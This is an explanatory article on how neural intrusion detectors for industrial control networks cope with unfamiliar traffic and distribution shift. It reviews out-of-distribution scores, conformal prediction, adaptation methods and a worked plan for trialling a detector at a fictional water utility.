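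The same survey helps explain why shutdowns are so costly. Only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they partly could, and 40% did not know. The security chiefs in a smaller SANS sample were far more confident, and all expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of their office systems.

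The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, used the 15% figure in its 17 November report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. Drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the coalition argues that US policy on AI security should focus on keeping essential services running during an attack. For someone setting a threshold, the 40% who did not know may matter more than the 15%, because an operator who doesn't know how long the plant can run by hand can't reliably estimate the cost of a shutdown.

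Detectors trained on old attacks have particular trouble when attacks change faster. ARTEX's original developer removed it from public view in October, but modified copies continue to spread, so a detector retrained on one version may soon face another. Some of the new activity should still be easy to flag, since automated tools can produce sudden bursts of traffic and create several accounts within seconds. But the FBI also warns that attackers are taking over service accounts and other machine credentials, which "blend into normal business operations", so a detector may catch the noisy start of an intrusion and miss what follows.

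Suppose that, in the cost example, a new kind of attack scores 1 on average instead of 3. At the threshold of 2.27, recall falls from 77% to 10%, and the plant's total cost rises to about $3.7 million a year, slightly more than with no detector. If the plant expected attacks to be ten times as frequent, the formula would lower the threshold to 1.50. The detector would still catch only 31% of the new attacks, and the plant would have 24 needless shutdowns a year.

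## Can a detector recognise unfamiliar traffic or be adapted to it?

A detector can recognise some unfamiliar traffic, and engineers can sometimes adapt it to a new network, but neither approach is reliable. Unfamiliarity scores work best when the new traffic looks very different from the training data, and engineers can't use them to tell whether the traffic is malicious. Adaptation can recover much of the lost performance, but either experts must label traffic or engineers must trust the detector's own labels.

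### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection scores how much an input differs from the training data, so that staff can check the highest-scoring inputs. The most common scores use numbers the neural network already computes. Let f_c(x) be the network's raw output for class c on input x, before conversion to probabilities.

The maximum softmax score is the highest probability assigned to any class:

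MSP(x) = max_c e^(f_c(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

It assumes that this probability is lower for unfamiliar inputs, as *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) explains in a comparison of such scores on brain recordings.

The energy score uses the raw outputs directly. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives it as

E(x) = −T log Σ_c e^(f_c(x)/T)

where T is a constant, usually 1. High energy means that none of the outputs is large, so the input doesn't strongly match any class.

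A distance score compares the input with the training examples. Let z be the values in the network's last hidden layer, μ_c their average for class c, and Σ their joint variation, as in the score of Shi and colleagues. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

It is large when an input lies far from the centre of every class.

These scores can disagree. In the following invented example, the first flow is typical of the training data.

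| Raw outputs (normal, attack) | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 | 0.999 | −8.0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.73 | −1.3 |
| −2, −9 | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| 50, −20 | 1.000 | −50.0 |

The softmax and energy scores both mark the flow with outputs 1 and 0 as unfamiliar. Only the energy score marks the flow with outputs −2 and −9, because softmax depends on the difference between the outputs, which is 7 both here and in the typical flow. Neither score marks the last flow, though its outputs could be so large because it lies far outside the training data.

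Distance can catch such cases, including the 1,400-byte packets in the earlier example, which lay nine standard deviations from the training mean. But distance in a hidden layer can miss even a large change in a feature that the network learned to ignore, because the change barely moves z.

*CITADEL* (2026), a detector of radio jamming in industrial networks, therefore averages the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and a third score based on reconstructing the input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that these scores work well for networks trained on varied images but degrade for those trained on one kind, such as industrial inspection photographs. Traffic from a single plant is similarly narrow, so the scores may also degrade for detectors trained on it, though the paper tested only images.

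### Results on network traffic

*NetMamba+* (2026) tested a successor to the pretrained NetMamba model. The researchers trained it to recognise encrypted traffic from 41 websites, then gave it traffic from four other datasets. They scored the traffic by the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The error rate in the table is the share of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) that the model misjudges when it judges 95% of the other correctly.

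| Unfamiliar traffic | AUROC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack dataset from networked devices | 0.983 | 4.6% |
| VPN traffic | 0.972 | 7.2% |
| Malware dataset, including normal applications | 0.967 | 10.7% |
| Other encrypted applications | 0.946 | 36.7% |

In the first row, the model flags about 95% of the attack dataset as unfamiliar, but also about 5% of the familiar traffic. On a network with 10 million familiar flows a day, that would be about 500,000 flags.

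The test was also easy. Each unfamiliar group came from a different dataset, so the model may have recognised differences between the recordings. Many flows in the attack dataset contain only packet headers, which makes them easy to distinguish from website visits. The ordinary applications in the last row scored almost as high as the attacks, so malicious behaviour is not the only thing that raises the score.

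Zaro's tests on unseen attack families were stricter, because the unseen attacks came from the same test network as the training data. Another detector in those tests learned to distinguish several attack classes and rejected flows with a low maximum softmax score, but it still performed worse on unseen attacks than on known ones.

Reported results can also make anomaly detectors look better than they are. *NetVAD* calculates that a competing detector with an F1 of 0.91 had a false-positive rate of 16%, which its developers had not reported.

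### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single verdict with a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Engineers first run the trained detector on n labelled examples that it did not train on, and calculate how poorly the correct label fits each one. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, uses the score

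s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

The engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the error rate they will tolerate, their threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new flow, the detector returns every label that fits well enough:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 95th-lowest score. If the new flow comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than q, and when it is, the set contains the correct label. This holds for any neural network, even a badly calibrated one.

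The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the examples and the new flow would not change their joint probability. A shift breaks this condition. If traffic at a new site tends to have higher scores, the set will omit the correct label more than 5% of the time, and the method does not show how much more.

Even without a shift, the 95% is an average over all traffic. If one flow in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that always returned the set {normal} would include the correct label 99.9% of the time and miss every attack.

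Li simulated a shift in traffic by randomly changing features that the sender can influence, such as packet counts and durations, and measured the effect on XGBoost and on three language models trained further to classify flows. The table gives the results for one of the language models, LLaMA3-8B, under the smaller of two shifts. Coverage is the share of flows whose set contains the correct label, and the target was 95%.

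| Dataset | Coverage after the shift | Coverage after recalibration | Correct label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 95% | 92% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 95% | 32% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 97% | 15% |

Li recalibrated by recalculating q from labelled flows changed in the same random way. This restored the coverage, but on CIC-IDS-2018 the sets then contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels. Random sets of that size would contain the correct label 84% of the time, so an analyst learns very little from such a set. On HIKARI-2021, the sets rarely contained more than one label. A new threshold can admit more labels, but it can't change the order in which the model ranks them.

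The average after recalibration also hid low coverage for some rare attacks. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage was only 60% for attacks on credentials. Using a separate threshold for each label raised this to 94%.

A method that takes less work uses unlabelled traffic from the new network and gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble it. In Li's tests this raised coverage to 90% on HIKARI-2021 and 51% on RT-IoT2022, but did not help on CIC-IDS-2018. With the larger shift, three runs on RT-IoT2022 gave coverage of 16%, 64% and 73%. Li attributes this variation to a lack of overlap between old and new traffic, which leaves a few old examples with nearly all the weight.

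Removing the vulnerable features worked better for this shift. On RT-IoT2022, Li retrained the language models on five features that the simulated changes could not affect, such as the number of packets the server sends back. Coverage then stayed the same under the shift, but accuracy on unchanged traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. A move to another site would probably alter those five features too, because different servers send different replies.

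### Unfamiliar is not the same as malicious

Even a perfect score for unfamiliarity would not separate attacks from normal traffic.

| | Normal | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A routine pump command: no flag | A harmful command sent with a valid password, or replayed readings: no flag |
| Unfamiliar | A new pump or a planned stoppage: flag | An attack with function codes the plant never uses: flag |

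A novelty score flags traffic for being unfamiliar, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, including 20,000 unfamiliar but harmless flows from a newly installed pump and 100 attack flows, 40 of which look unfamiliar. A perfect novelty score would flag 20,040 flows. Only 40 of those (0.2%) would be attacks, and it would miss the other 60 attack flows.

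Telling the pump from the attack requires other information, such as a maintenance schedule, a list of approved devices or a physical rule about the process. A novelty flag is still useful as a reason to distrust the detector's classification, if staff have time to check it. Li suggests sending a flow to an analyst whenever the conformal set does not contain exactly one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, the sets contained 4.2 labels on average after recalibration, so this rule would send most of the traffic to analysts.

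Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone if nothing restricts what the unfamiliar data may look like. One obstacle is that an attack and a routine command can produce the same feature vector, in which case any score computed from it will be the same for both. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, so the proof doesn't rule out success against a limited range of unfamiliar traffic. An operator would need reason to believe that future attacks will fall within that range.

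### Noticing that traffic has shifted

Adaptation usually begins with a test of whether the traffic has changed enough to justify an update. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) estimate the probability that each flow is normal, and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much these probabilities differ between old and new traffic. They then pool the flows and split them at random many times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the old and new traffic, they conclude that the traffic has shifted.

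With millions of flows, a statistical test for distribution shift can detect differences too small to matter, and it doesn't measure how much a shift harms the detector's performance. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight classification tasks on supply-chain data from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests reported a shift in all eight, but the loss of conformal coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70% and barely correlated with the size of the measured shift. If network traffic behaves similarly, an operator needs some labelled examples to find out whether a shift has harmed the detector's performance.

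### Choosing and labelling samples

Labelling takes a lot of expert time. In the tests by Hakim and colleagues, the LSTM improved substantially with 2,961 labelled records from the new network. If each record took five minutes to label, the work would take 247 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. An expert at a real plant might also check thousands of flows without finding an attack.

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented OWAD, an early attempt to reduce this work. OWAD updates anomaly detectors when normal behaviour changes. As Mousavipour and colleagues describe it, the method searches for a small set of old and new samples that reproduces the new distribution, so that people have fewer samples to label. It still needs confirmed normal data from the new period, which is hard to obtain on a network that may already contain an intruder.

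Mousavipour and colleagues tried to remove manual labelling altogether. Their detector is an autoencoder trained on labelled normal and attack flows, so that its internal representations of normal flows are similar to each other and different from those of attacks. For each new flow, it measures the similarity to the average normal flow. Two bell curves are fitted to the old training data, one for normal traffic and one for attacks, and the detector assigns the label whose curve makes the measured similarity more likely. It then retrains on a selection of the flows it has labelled.

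Retraining a detector on its own labels can reinforce its errors. Suppose that similarity averages 0.9 for normal flows, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new pump's harmless flows have a similarity of 0.7. This is four standard deviations from the normal mean but only two from the attack mean, so the procedure labels the flows as attacks. Retraining on these labels makes the detector flag the pump more confidently. Likewise, an attack that the detector first passed as normal becomes a training example of normal traffic.

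Such errors can be common. Mousavipour and colleagues compared their labelling rule with an older one that passed only 78% of normal traffic before adaptation, so it would have labelled 22% of the normal flows as attacks.

### Updating without forgetting

A neural network trained only on new samples may stop recognising what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. OWAD counters this by estimating how important each adjustable number θᵢ was for the old data and penalising changes to the important ones. The usual form of this method is

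L = L_new + λ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where L_new is the loss on the new samples, Ωᵢ is the estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Mousavipour and colleagues instead keep a frozen copy of the old network and penalise the updated network if it changes which samples resemble each other. Two flows that the old network represented similarly should remain similar after the update, even if both representations have changed. This lets the network change more freely than a penalty on individual numbers does, but it also preserves any mistaken similarities in the old network.

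They tested the method on Kyoto2006+, a long-running recording of traffic at Kyoto University. They trained the detector on traffic from 2007, adapted it with traffic from 2011 and tested it on later samples up to 2014. In a second experiment, they trained it on CIC-IDS2017 and adapted it to CIC-DDoS2019. The method needed the old labelled data and a large amount of unlabelled new traffic. Its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's and up to 7.42% higher than that of SSF, another method that updates detectors over time.

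The second experiment is weak evidence. Only 24,919 of its 1,270,155 normal flows from 2019 were real. Mousavipour and colleagues generated the other 98% by interpolating between real ones, apparently before they separated the adaptation data from the test data. Many test flows could therefore be close copies of flows used for adaptation. The researchers also kept addresses, flow identifiers and timestamps among the features, which a detector could use as shortcuts in a staged dataset. The Kyoto results don't depend on the synthetic flows and are more convincing.

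### Borrowing labels from another plant

A newly built plant has no labelled attacks of its own, but another plant may. Domain adaptation uses labelled data from one network, called the source, and unlabelled data from another, called the target. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) applied it to traffic from a gas pipeline system and a water storage tank.

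The two systems record different features, so the method first compresses each system's data to the same number of dimensions. It then sorts the samples of each system into clusters and pairs every target cluster with the most similar source cluster. Finally, it learns a projection that brings the paired samples closer together and trains a classifier on the projected source data. The loss has roughly this form:

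L = L_class + λ Σ ‖h_source − h_target‖²

L_class is the classification error on the labelled source data, and the sum measures the distance between paired samples after projection.

Each test changed both the plant and the type of attack. The table compares the adapted detector's score with the best score from five ordinary classifiers, including a small neural network.

| Source → target | Accuracy, adapted | Accuracy, best ordinary | F1, adapted | F1, best ordinary |
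|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, denial of service → water, false readings | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Gas, false readings → water, parameter commands | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Water, denial of service → gas, false readings | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Water, false readings → gas, parameter commands | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

This is a large improvement, but the target data already contained the new attack when the method aligned the two systems. The accuracy and F1 figures also imply that attacks made up roughly a third or more of the target traffic in every test. Traffic at a real plant may contain no attacks. The method would still pair every cluster of harmless traffic with something in the source data, possibly a cluster of attacks, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

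The adapted detectors also made too many errors for routine use, misjudging 13% to 19% of samples. Wang does not report false-positive rates, but the detectors could meet a false-positive limit of 0.1% only if almost all of these errors were missed attacks. The method could help engineers build a first detector for a new plant, but they would need labelled local data to measure how well it works there.

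### When an update learns an attack as normal

Automatic updates are risky because an attack can cause the same statistical changes as new equipment. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses an LSTM to predict upcoming records and flags those that differ too much from the prediction. The system compares the share of flagged records in a recent window with the share in the previous window. If the share rises enough, the system starts collecting new records. If it rises further, the system retrains the LSTM on those records without anyone checking whether they are normal.

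Updating the predictor modestly raised its area under the curve (AUC) on the two datasets from networked devices, from 80.3% to 83.1% on WUSTL-IIoT and from 79.3% to 80.7% on IoTID20. On KDDCup99, a much older dataset, the AUC rose from 82.2% to 89.7%.

The procedure ignores a brief rise in flagged records, but a lasting rise triggers retraining, and a long attack could cause one. Raeiszadeh and colleagues also tune the system's settings to minimise the overall share of flagged records, which falls when there are fewer false alarms but also when attacks are missed. They did not test retraining on data from an attack, so the risk is inferred from the design and has not been measured.

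Shi and colleagues observed such a loss when an update made GeCo miss almost all attack samples at SWaT, even though their procedure paused updates when there were many alarms. Pausing updates this way can't help with an attack that raises few alarms, such as the intrusion at Littleton.

Slow changes can go undetected even under a cautious rule. The earlier pressure sensor has a mean of 5.0 bar, a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and a limit of three standard deviations. If the detector resets the mean each night to that day's average, and false readings rise by 0.1 bar a day, the daily average stays within one standard deviation of the latest mean. After ten days, the detector treats 6.0 bar as normal.

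A second detector that kept the original mean would flag the average reading on the fourth day. It would also flag a sensor whose readings had shifted by the same amount with age, so someone would have to inspect the sensor or compare it with another instrument to find the cause. Staff can run an older version of the detector alongside the updated one to see where the two disagree. The disagreement doesn't establish which version is right, but they can check those cases before accepting the update.

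### What larger pretrained models add

Another approach is to pretrain a detector so that it needs less adaptation. Pretraining can improve results on familiar kinds of traffic. *NetMamba+* reports that removing pretraining from the simpler NetMamba model lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on four datasets and raised it slightly on a fifth. The training and test data came from random splits of the same datasets, so these results don't measure performance on unfamiliar traffic.

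When flows were sorted by date, the accuracy of *NetMamba+* on later traffic was only 0.4% lower on the dataset of 41 websites, but 8.5% lower on another set of encrypted applications. Changing the encryption settings reduced accuracy far more. *UniAlign* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on traffic from the website dataset that used two encryption methods and tested it on traffic that used a third. Its average accuracy was 68%, compared with 97% on the original paper's random split. The two experiments used different numbers of flows, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

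UniAlign is a training method that needs no data from the new network, but it does need recordings from several networks or conditions. It penalises differences between these recordings in the average and spread of the model's internal values. It also averages versions of the model from a stable stretch of training. UniAlign raised accuracy on the unfamiliar encryption method from 68% to 71%, so most of the drop in accuracy remained.

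The results on attacks look better. Wang and colleagues trained on three days of attack traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the fourth, using each day as the test in turn. UniAlign raised the average F1 of the NetMamba+ model from 0.925 to 0.944, but several competing methods scored higher, the best reaching 0.964. However, the researchers had added 0.5% of the following day's attack traffic to each day's data because the task was otherwise too difficult. In most of the tests, the training data therefore included a few examples of the attacks in the test data. All four days also came from the same test network.

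General-purpose language models gave no clear protection against the shift either, at least in one test. Li converted flow features into text and trained LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B to name the type of traffic. Each has 7 to 8 billion adjustable numbers, compared with about 2 million in NetMamba+. All three were more than 99% accurate on unchanged RT-IoT2022 traffic. After the random feature changes, LLaMA3-8B ranked the correct label first for only 15% of flows. Conformal coverage also fell sharply, and in the same way, for all three language models and for XGBoost.

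## How can an operator test a detector before relying on it?

An operator can test a detector in five steps, starting with quick checks on recorded data and ending with a long trial on the live network. These tests can measure false alarms fairly well, because every site has plenty of normal traffic. They are much less useful for measuring missed attacks, because nearly all attack samples have to come from somewhere else.

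| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the site's data with the training data | Wrong units, missing fields, unfamiliar values | Whether the detector copes with them |
| Test on networks and attack types kept out of training | How far recall depends on familiar examples | Performance on this site's traffic |
| Recalculate precision with the site's base rate | What share of alarms will be real | How many attacks will actually come |
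| Fix the alarm budget, then measure recall | Recall at a workload that staff can handle | Recall on attacks missing from the test |
| Run silently on the live network | False alarms through maintenance and the seasons | Missed attacks |

Alderbrook Water, a fictional utility used here as an example, runs a treatment works and six pumping stations. Its network produces 20,000 flow records a day. A vendor offers it a neural detector trained on flows from two larger waterworks. All of Alderbrook's figures are invented.

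### Comparing the site's data with the training data

Alderbrook's engineers first ask the vendor which flow tool produced the training data, with which settings and units, and how it filled missing fields. *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) treats a flow record as the product of the communication itself, the network that carries it and the configuration of the flow tool. The vendor's answers matter because only the communication can be a sign of an attack.

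They recommend removing as many traces of the network and the recording tool from the records as possible. Engineers can replace each address with a note of whether the machine is inside or outside the site, and group port numbers into the three official ranges. If one tool allows longer records than another, they can discard the longest records, cap their durations or split them. With a 300-second limit, splitting turns a 700-second record into records of 300, 300 and 100 seconds. These steps may not remove every shortcut, since the detectors in Hakim and colleagues' tests still relied on ports after similar grouping.

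The engineers then compare the values of each feature. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether new loan applicants resemble those behind a credit-scoring model. It divides the range of a feature into bins and compares the share of records in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the training data in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of the site's data in the same bin. PSI is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, so it is zero when the shares match. By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large change.

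For flow duration, Alderbrook gets these figures:

| Duration | Training data | Alderbrook | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 60% | 33% | 0.161 |
| 1 to 30 seconds | 30% | 17% | 0.074 |
| Over 30 seconds | 10% | 50% | 0.644 |

The total PSI is 0.88, far above the usual limit, because of a setting for record length. The vendor's tool allowed records of up to 600 seconds, while Alderbrook's closes them after 60, so a nine-minute session becomes nine records instead of one. After the engineers change the setting, the PSI falls to 0.01.

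A low PSI is weaker evidence that two datasets are similar than a high PSI is that they differ. The index checks one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features combine. It also barely changes when rare values appear. A harmless activity that accounts for one flow in 10,000 has little effect on the shares, but it could cause two false alarms a day at Alderbrook. The engineers should therefore also count the flows with any value outside the range of the training data. A bin that is empty in one of the datasets makes the PSI infinite or undefined, so analysts usually give it a small minimum share.

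A high PSI doesn't prove that the detector will fail either. In the supply-chain study described earlier, the size of a shift was a poor guide to how much harm it did. Engineers can use the index to decide where to look, but they still have to test the detector.

### Borrowing attacks from other networks

The vendor's score on a random split of its own data is of little use to Alderbrook. Alderbrook would do better to ask for results on whole attack campaigns, attack types and networks that the vendor kept out of training. If the vendor has recordings from two waterworks, it can train the detector on each one and test it on the other, and it should report both results.

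This still leaves out Alderbrook's own traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues built XeNIDS, a framework that combines one network's normal traffic with attacks recorded elsewhere. It converts the flow records from several datasets to a common format, then separates normal traffic from each type of attack. It assembles training and test sets from these parts, then trains and tests the detectors.

In every XeNIDS test, the normal traffic in both the training and test sets comes from the network the detector is meant to protect. The attacks can come from that network or from others, and the test set can contain the attack types used in training or different ones. These choices give ten kinds of test. Most earlier studies used only two of them, with all the data from a single network.

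Apruzzese and colleagues tried three of the ten on six public datasets, using random forests. Detectors trained on CTU13, a recording of botnet traffic, had an F1 of about 0.99 on that dataset. Their F1 fell by about 20% on botnets from other networks and was only 0.38 on denial-of-service attacks. When the researchers added samples of the other datasets' attacks to the training data, F1 returned to 0.99.

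The scores on unfamiliar attacks, even the low ones, may be too favourable. Each detector was a group of specialist models, one per attack type. For unfamiliar attacks, the researchers used labelled samples of the new attack to find the specialist that did best on it, and reported that specialist's result. An operator facing a new attack has no such samples.

The more serious problem is that attack traffic borrowed from another network also carries that network's characteristics, so a detector can score almost perfectly by recognising where a flow came from. Apruzzese and colleagues checked for this by comparing the importance of features in detectors of the same botnet on four networks. The importance of most features differed between detectors, and the researchers could not rule out that some detectors had learned differences between networks. They recommend that owners confirm such results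 with a controlled attack on their own network.

They also advise against moving a trained model from one network to another, because networks differ so much. This gives Alderbrook a reason to ask the vendor to retrain the detector with Alderbrook's normal flows. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that if the normal traffic in training and testing comes from the network where the detector will run, the false-positive rate in use will match the rate in the test. That holds only while the traffic stays the same. At the SWaT plant, the false-positive rate rose about tenfold within two years.

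### Generating attack traffic for the test

An operator can also produce its own attack samples without touching the live network. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for this. A short configuration file describes an attacking machine, one or more targets, the network conditions between them and the label for the resulting records. ConCap creates these machines in isolated software containers and runs the attack there. It captures the packets at each target, converts them to flows with CICFlowMeter or Argus and labels the flows. The labels are reliable because no normal traffic is present.

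To check how realistic ConCap's traffic was, the researchers repeated ten network activities between two physical machines. Both set-ups produced the same number of flow records for each activity, but packet counts sometimes differed widely. One file transfer took 4,910 packets on the physical machines and 1,675 in ConCap. A detector that relies on packet counts could therefore treat the two versions differently.

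The generated samples worked well for detecting password guessing. The researchers recorded normal traffic from a home network with about 50 active devices and trained five kinds of detector on it, including a deep neural network. Detectors that had learned the attack only from ConCap's samples flagged more than 99.9% of the attack flows when one real laptop attacked another, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

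Verkerken and colleagues also used ConCap to test existing detectors on unfamiliar attacks. They trained ten detectors on every attack type in corrected versions of the two Canadian datasets. They then generated test traffic from three newly published exploits under more than 320 combinations of network conditions. Recall was always below 60% and usually below 25%. The artificial setting is unlikely to explain most of the low recall, because detectors trained on password guessing in the same datasets caught at least 85% of the password-guessing attacks generated with ConCap.

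Alderbrook can run ConCap with its own flow tool settings and with delays like those on its radio links to the pumping stations. Engineers can then mix the resulting attack flows with recorded normal flows and feed them to a copy of the detector. But the published experiments involve ordinary services such as web servers and remote logins. To test attacks on a pump controller, the engineers would need a software version of the controller. They would also need to simulate the process readings separately, because the containers don't reproduce the physical water system.

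### Using the site's base rate and alarm budget

The vendor reports a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, measured on data in which 20% of the flows were attacks. With those figures, 99.5% of alarms are real.

Suppose Alderbrook suffers one intrusion a year, which produces 50 of the year's 7.3 million flows. The same detector would flag 40 of the attack flows and about 7,300 normal ones, so only 0.5% of its alarms would be real. Nobody knows how many intrusions to expect, so the engineers repeat the calculation for ten a year and get about 5%. The decision is the same in both cases, because 20 false alarms a day are far too many for staff who can investigate only one a week.

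Alderbrook's alarm budget is one false alarm a week, counting alarms about the same two machines within an hour as one. The engineers run the detector on 60 days of recorded normal traffic, for which the budget allows eight alarms. They choose a stricter threshold that gives four, to leave a margin.

Only then do they measure recall. They test the detector on 50 staged attacks, counting each attack once however many flows it produces.

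| Attack | Caught at the vendor's threshold | Caught at Alderbrook's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Floods of requests | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Password guessing | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| One harmful command from a valid account | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 40 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

Overall recall falls from 80% to 64%, but that average depends on how many attacks of each type the engineers staged, so the rows for each attack type are more useful. The detector works well against floods and catches just over half of the password guessing, but it cannot detect a harmful command because flow records do not include the command's value. Alderbrook needs another defence against such commands, whatever threshold it chooses.

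### How many quiet days are enough?

The four alarms in the recorded data do not prove that the detector meets its budget, because the engineers used the same data to choose the threshold. They need new data, and the best source is a silent trial. The detector receives a copy of the live traffic and logs its results, but it sends no alarms to the control room and takes no action. The existing defences keep running during the trial.

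A simple rule shows how long the trial must last. If the detector has a false-positive rate F, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent decisions is

(1 − F)ⁿ

The largest rate that still gives such a quiet trial a 5% chance is the one for which (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05. For small F, this gives

F ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n decisions without a false alarm, an operator can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 3/n. Alderbrook allows at most one false alarm a week, or one in 140,000 flows. To be that confident of meeting this limit, it needs 420,000 flows without a false alarm, which takes 21 days.

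Flows are rarely independent, however, so counting grouped alarms and days is safer. If grouped alarms arise independently and at a steady rate, d days without an alarm give an upper bound of 3/d a day on that rate, which again gives 21 days for Alderbrook.

Requiring complete silence is harsh on a good detector. One that averages a false alarm every two weeks is well within the budget, but it has only a 22% chance of staying quiet for 21 days. A longer trial can allow a few alarms and give the same 95% confidence:

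| False alarms during the trial | Days needed to show at most one a week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 34 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 55 |
| 4 | 65 |

With a 65-day trial that allows four alarms, the same detector's chance of passing rises to about 50%. The operator must choose the trial's length and the number of alarms allowed in advance, because one who extends a trial until the figures look good will eventually pass some detectors that exceed the budget.

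A strict limit on false alarms takes a long trial to verify. An operator would need about 18 months without a false alarm to show that a detector raises at most one every six months, a rate that may still be too high for industry.

The rule also works only if the false alarm rate is steady, which is rare at industrial sites. Three quiet weeks in February don't show how the detector will perform during summer demand or the annual overhaul. Alderbrook therefore runs its trial for a full year, during which the detector raises 20 false alarms. The average of 0.4 a week is within the budget, but 14 of the alarms come during two weeks of pump maintenance in April, a rate of seven a week. Only six come in the other 50 weeks.

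One response is to suppress alarms during planned work. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), an explanatory paper from the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes this as a sign of a mature monitoring system. Suppressing alarms reduces staff workload, but it also removes protection while contractors connect their own laptops to the controllers. Alderbrook could instead send these alarms to the maintenance supervisor, who knows what work is under way.

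### Why quiet days say nothing about missed attacks

The same trial cannot bound the share of attacks that the detector misses. Suppose the live traffic contains n normal decisions and m attacks, all independent, and the detector has recall R. The chance that it raises no alarm at all is

(1 − F)ⁿ · (1 − R)ᵐ

If there were no attacks, m is zero and the second factor equals 1 for every value of R, so the share of attacks a detector can catch has no effect on its chance of staying quiet. If there were attacks that nobody noticed, a worse detector is more likely to stay quiet, and in either case a detector that was switched off would pass the 21-day test.

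The same rule applies to attack samples. If the detector catches all of m independent attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/m of such attacks. This upper bound is about 10% for 30 attacks and 1% for 300. All 20 of Alderbrook's floods were detected, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/m), still gives an upper bound of about 14%.

Generating more samples does not help much if they are all alike. Verkerken and colleagues ran the same password-guessing attack 100 times in ConCap, and every run produced 680 CICFlowMeter records. Those 68,000 records are good evidence about one attack with one set of options, but they do not count as 68,000 independent attacks. The bound also does not cover kinds of attack that the operator did not test.

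The existing defences can supply a few real attack samples during the trial. If Alderbrook's signature tool catches an intrusion, the engineers can check whether the detector flagged it too. These cases are useful, but they include only attacks that another tool could already recognise.

### Watching the detector after approval

Approval is based on the network as it was during the trial, so the operator has to keep checking whether the network has changed. Every week, Alderbrook recalculates the PSI of each feature and counts missing values. It repeats the earlier tests whenever someone updates the flow tool or the vendor supplies a new version of the detector.

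It also tracks the number of false alarms. Outside maintenance, the trial produced six in 50 weeks, or 0.12 a week. At that rate, two or more should occur in the same week by chance only about once in three years, so a second false alarm in a week is a reason to look for a change.

A detector that normally raises a false alarm every eight weeks can stop working without anyone noticing, because long silences are normal. Each week, Alderbrook therefore schedules a harmless test connection that should always trigger an alarm. If the alarm reaches staff, they know that the detector is still receiving data and that its alarms get through, but not that it can detect a new attack.

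The utility should decide in advance when it will stop relying on the detector. Alderbrook's conditions are:

- the weekly test connection raises no alarm;
- a field that the detector uses is missing or has changed its units;
- the PSI of an important feature exceeds 0.25 and nobody can explain why;
- false alarms exceed the budget for three weeks in a row outside planned work.

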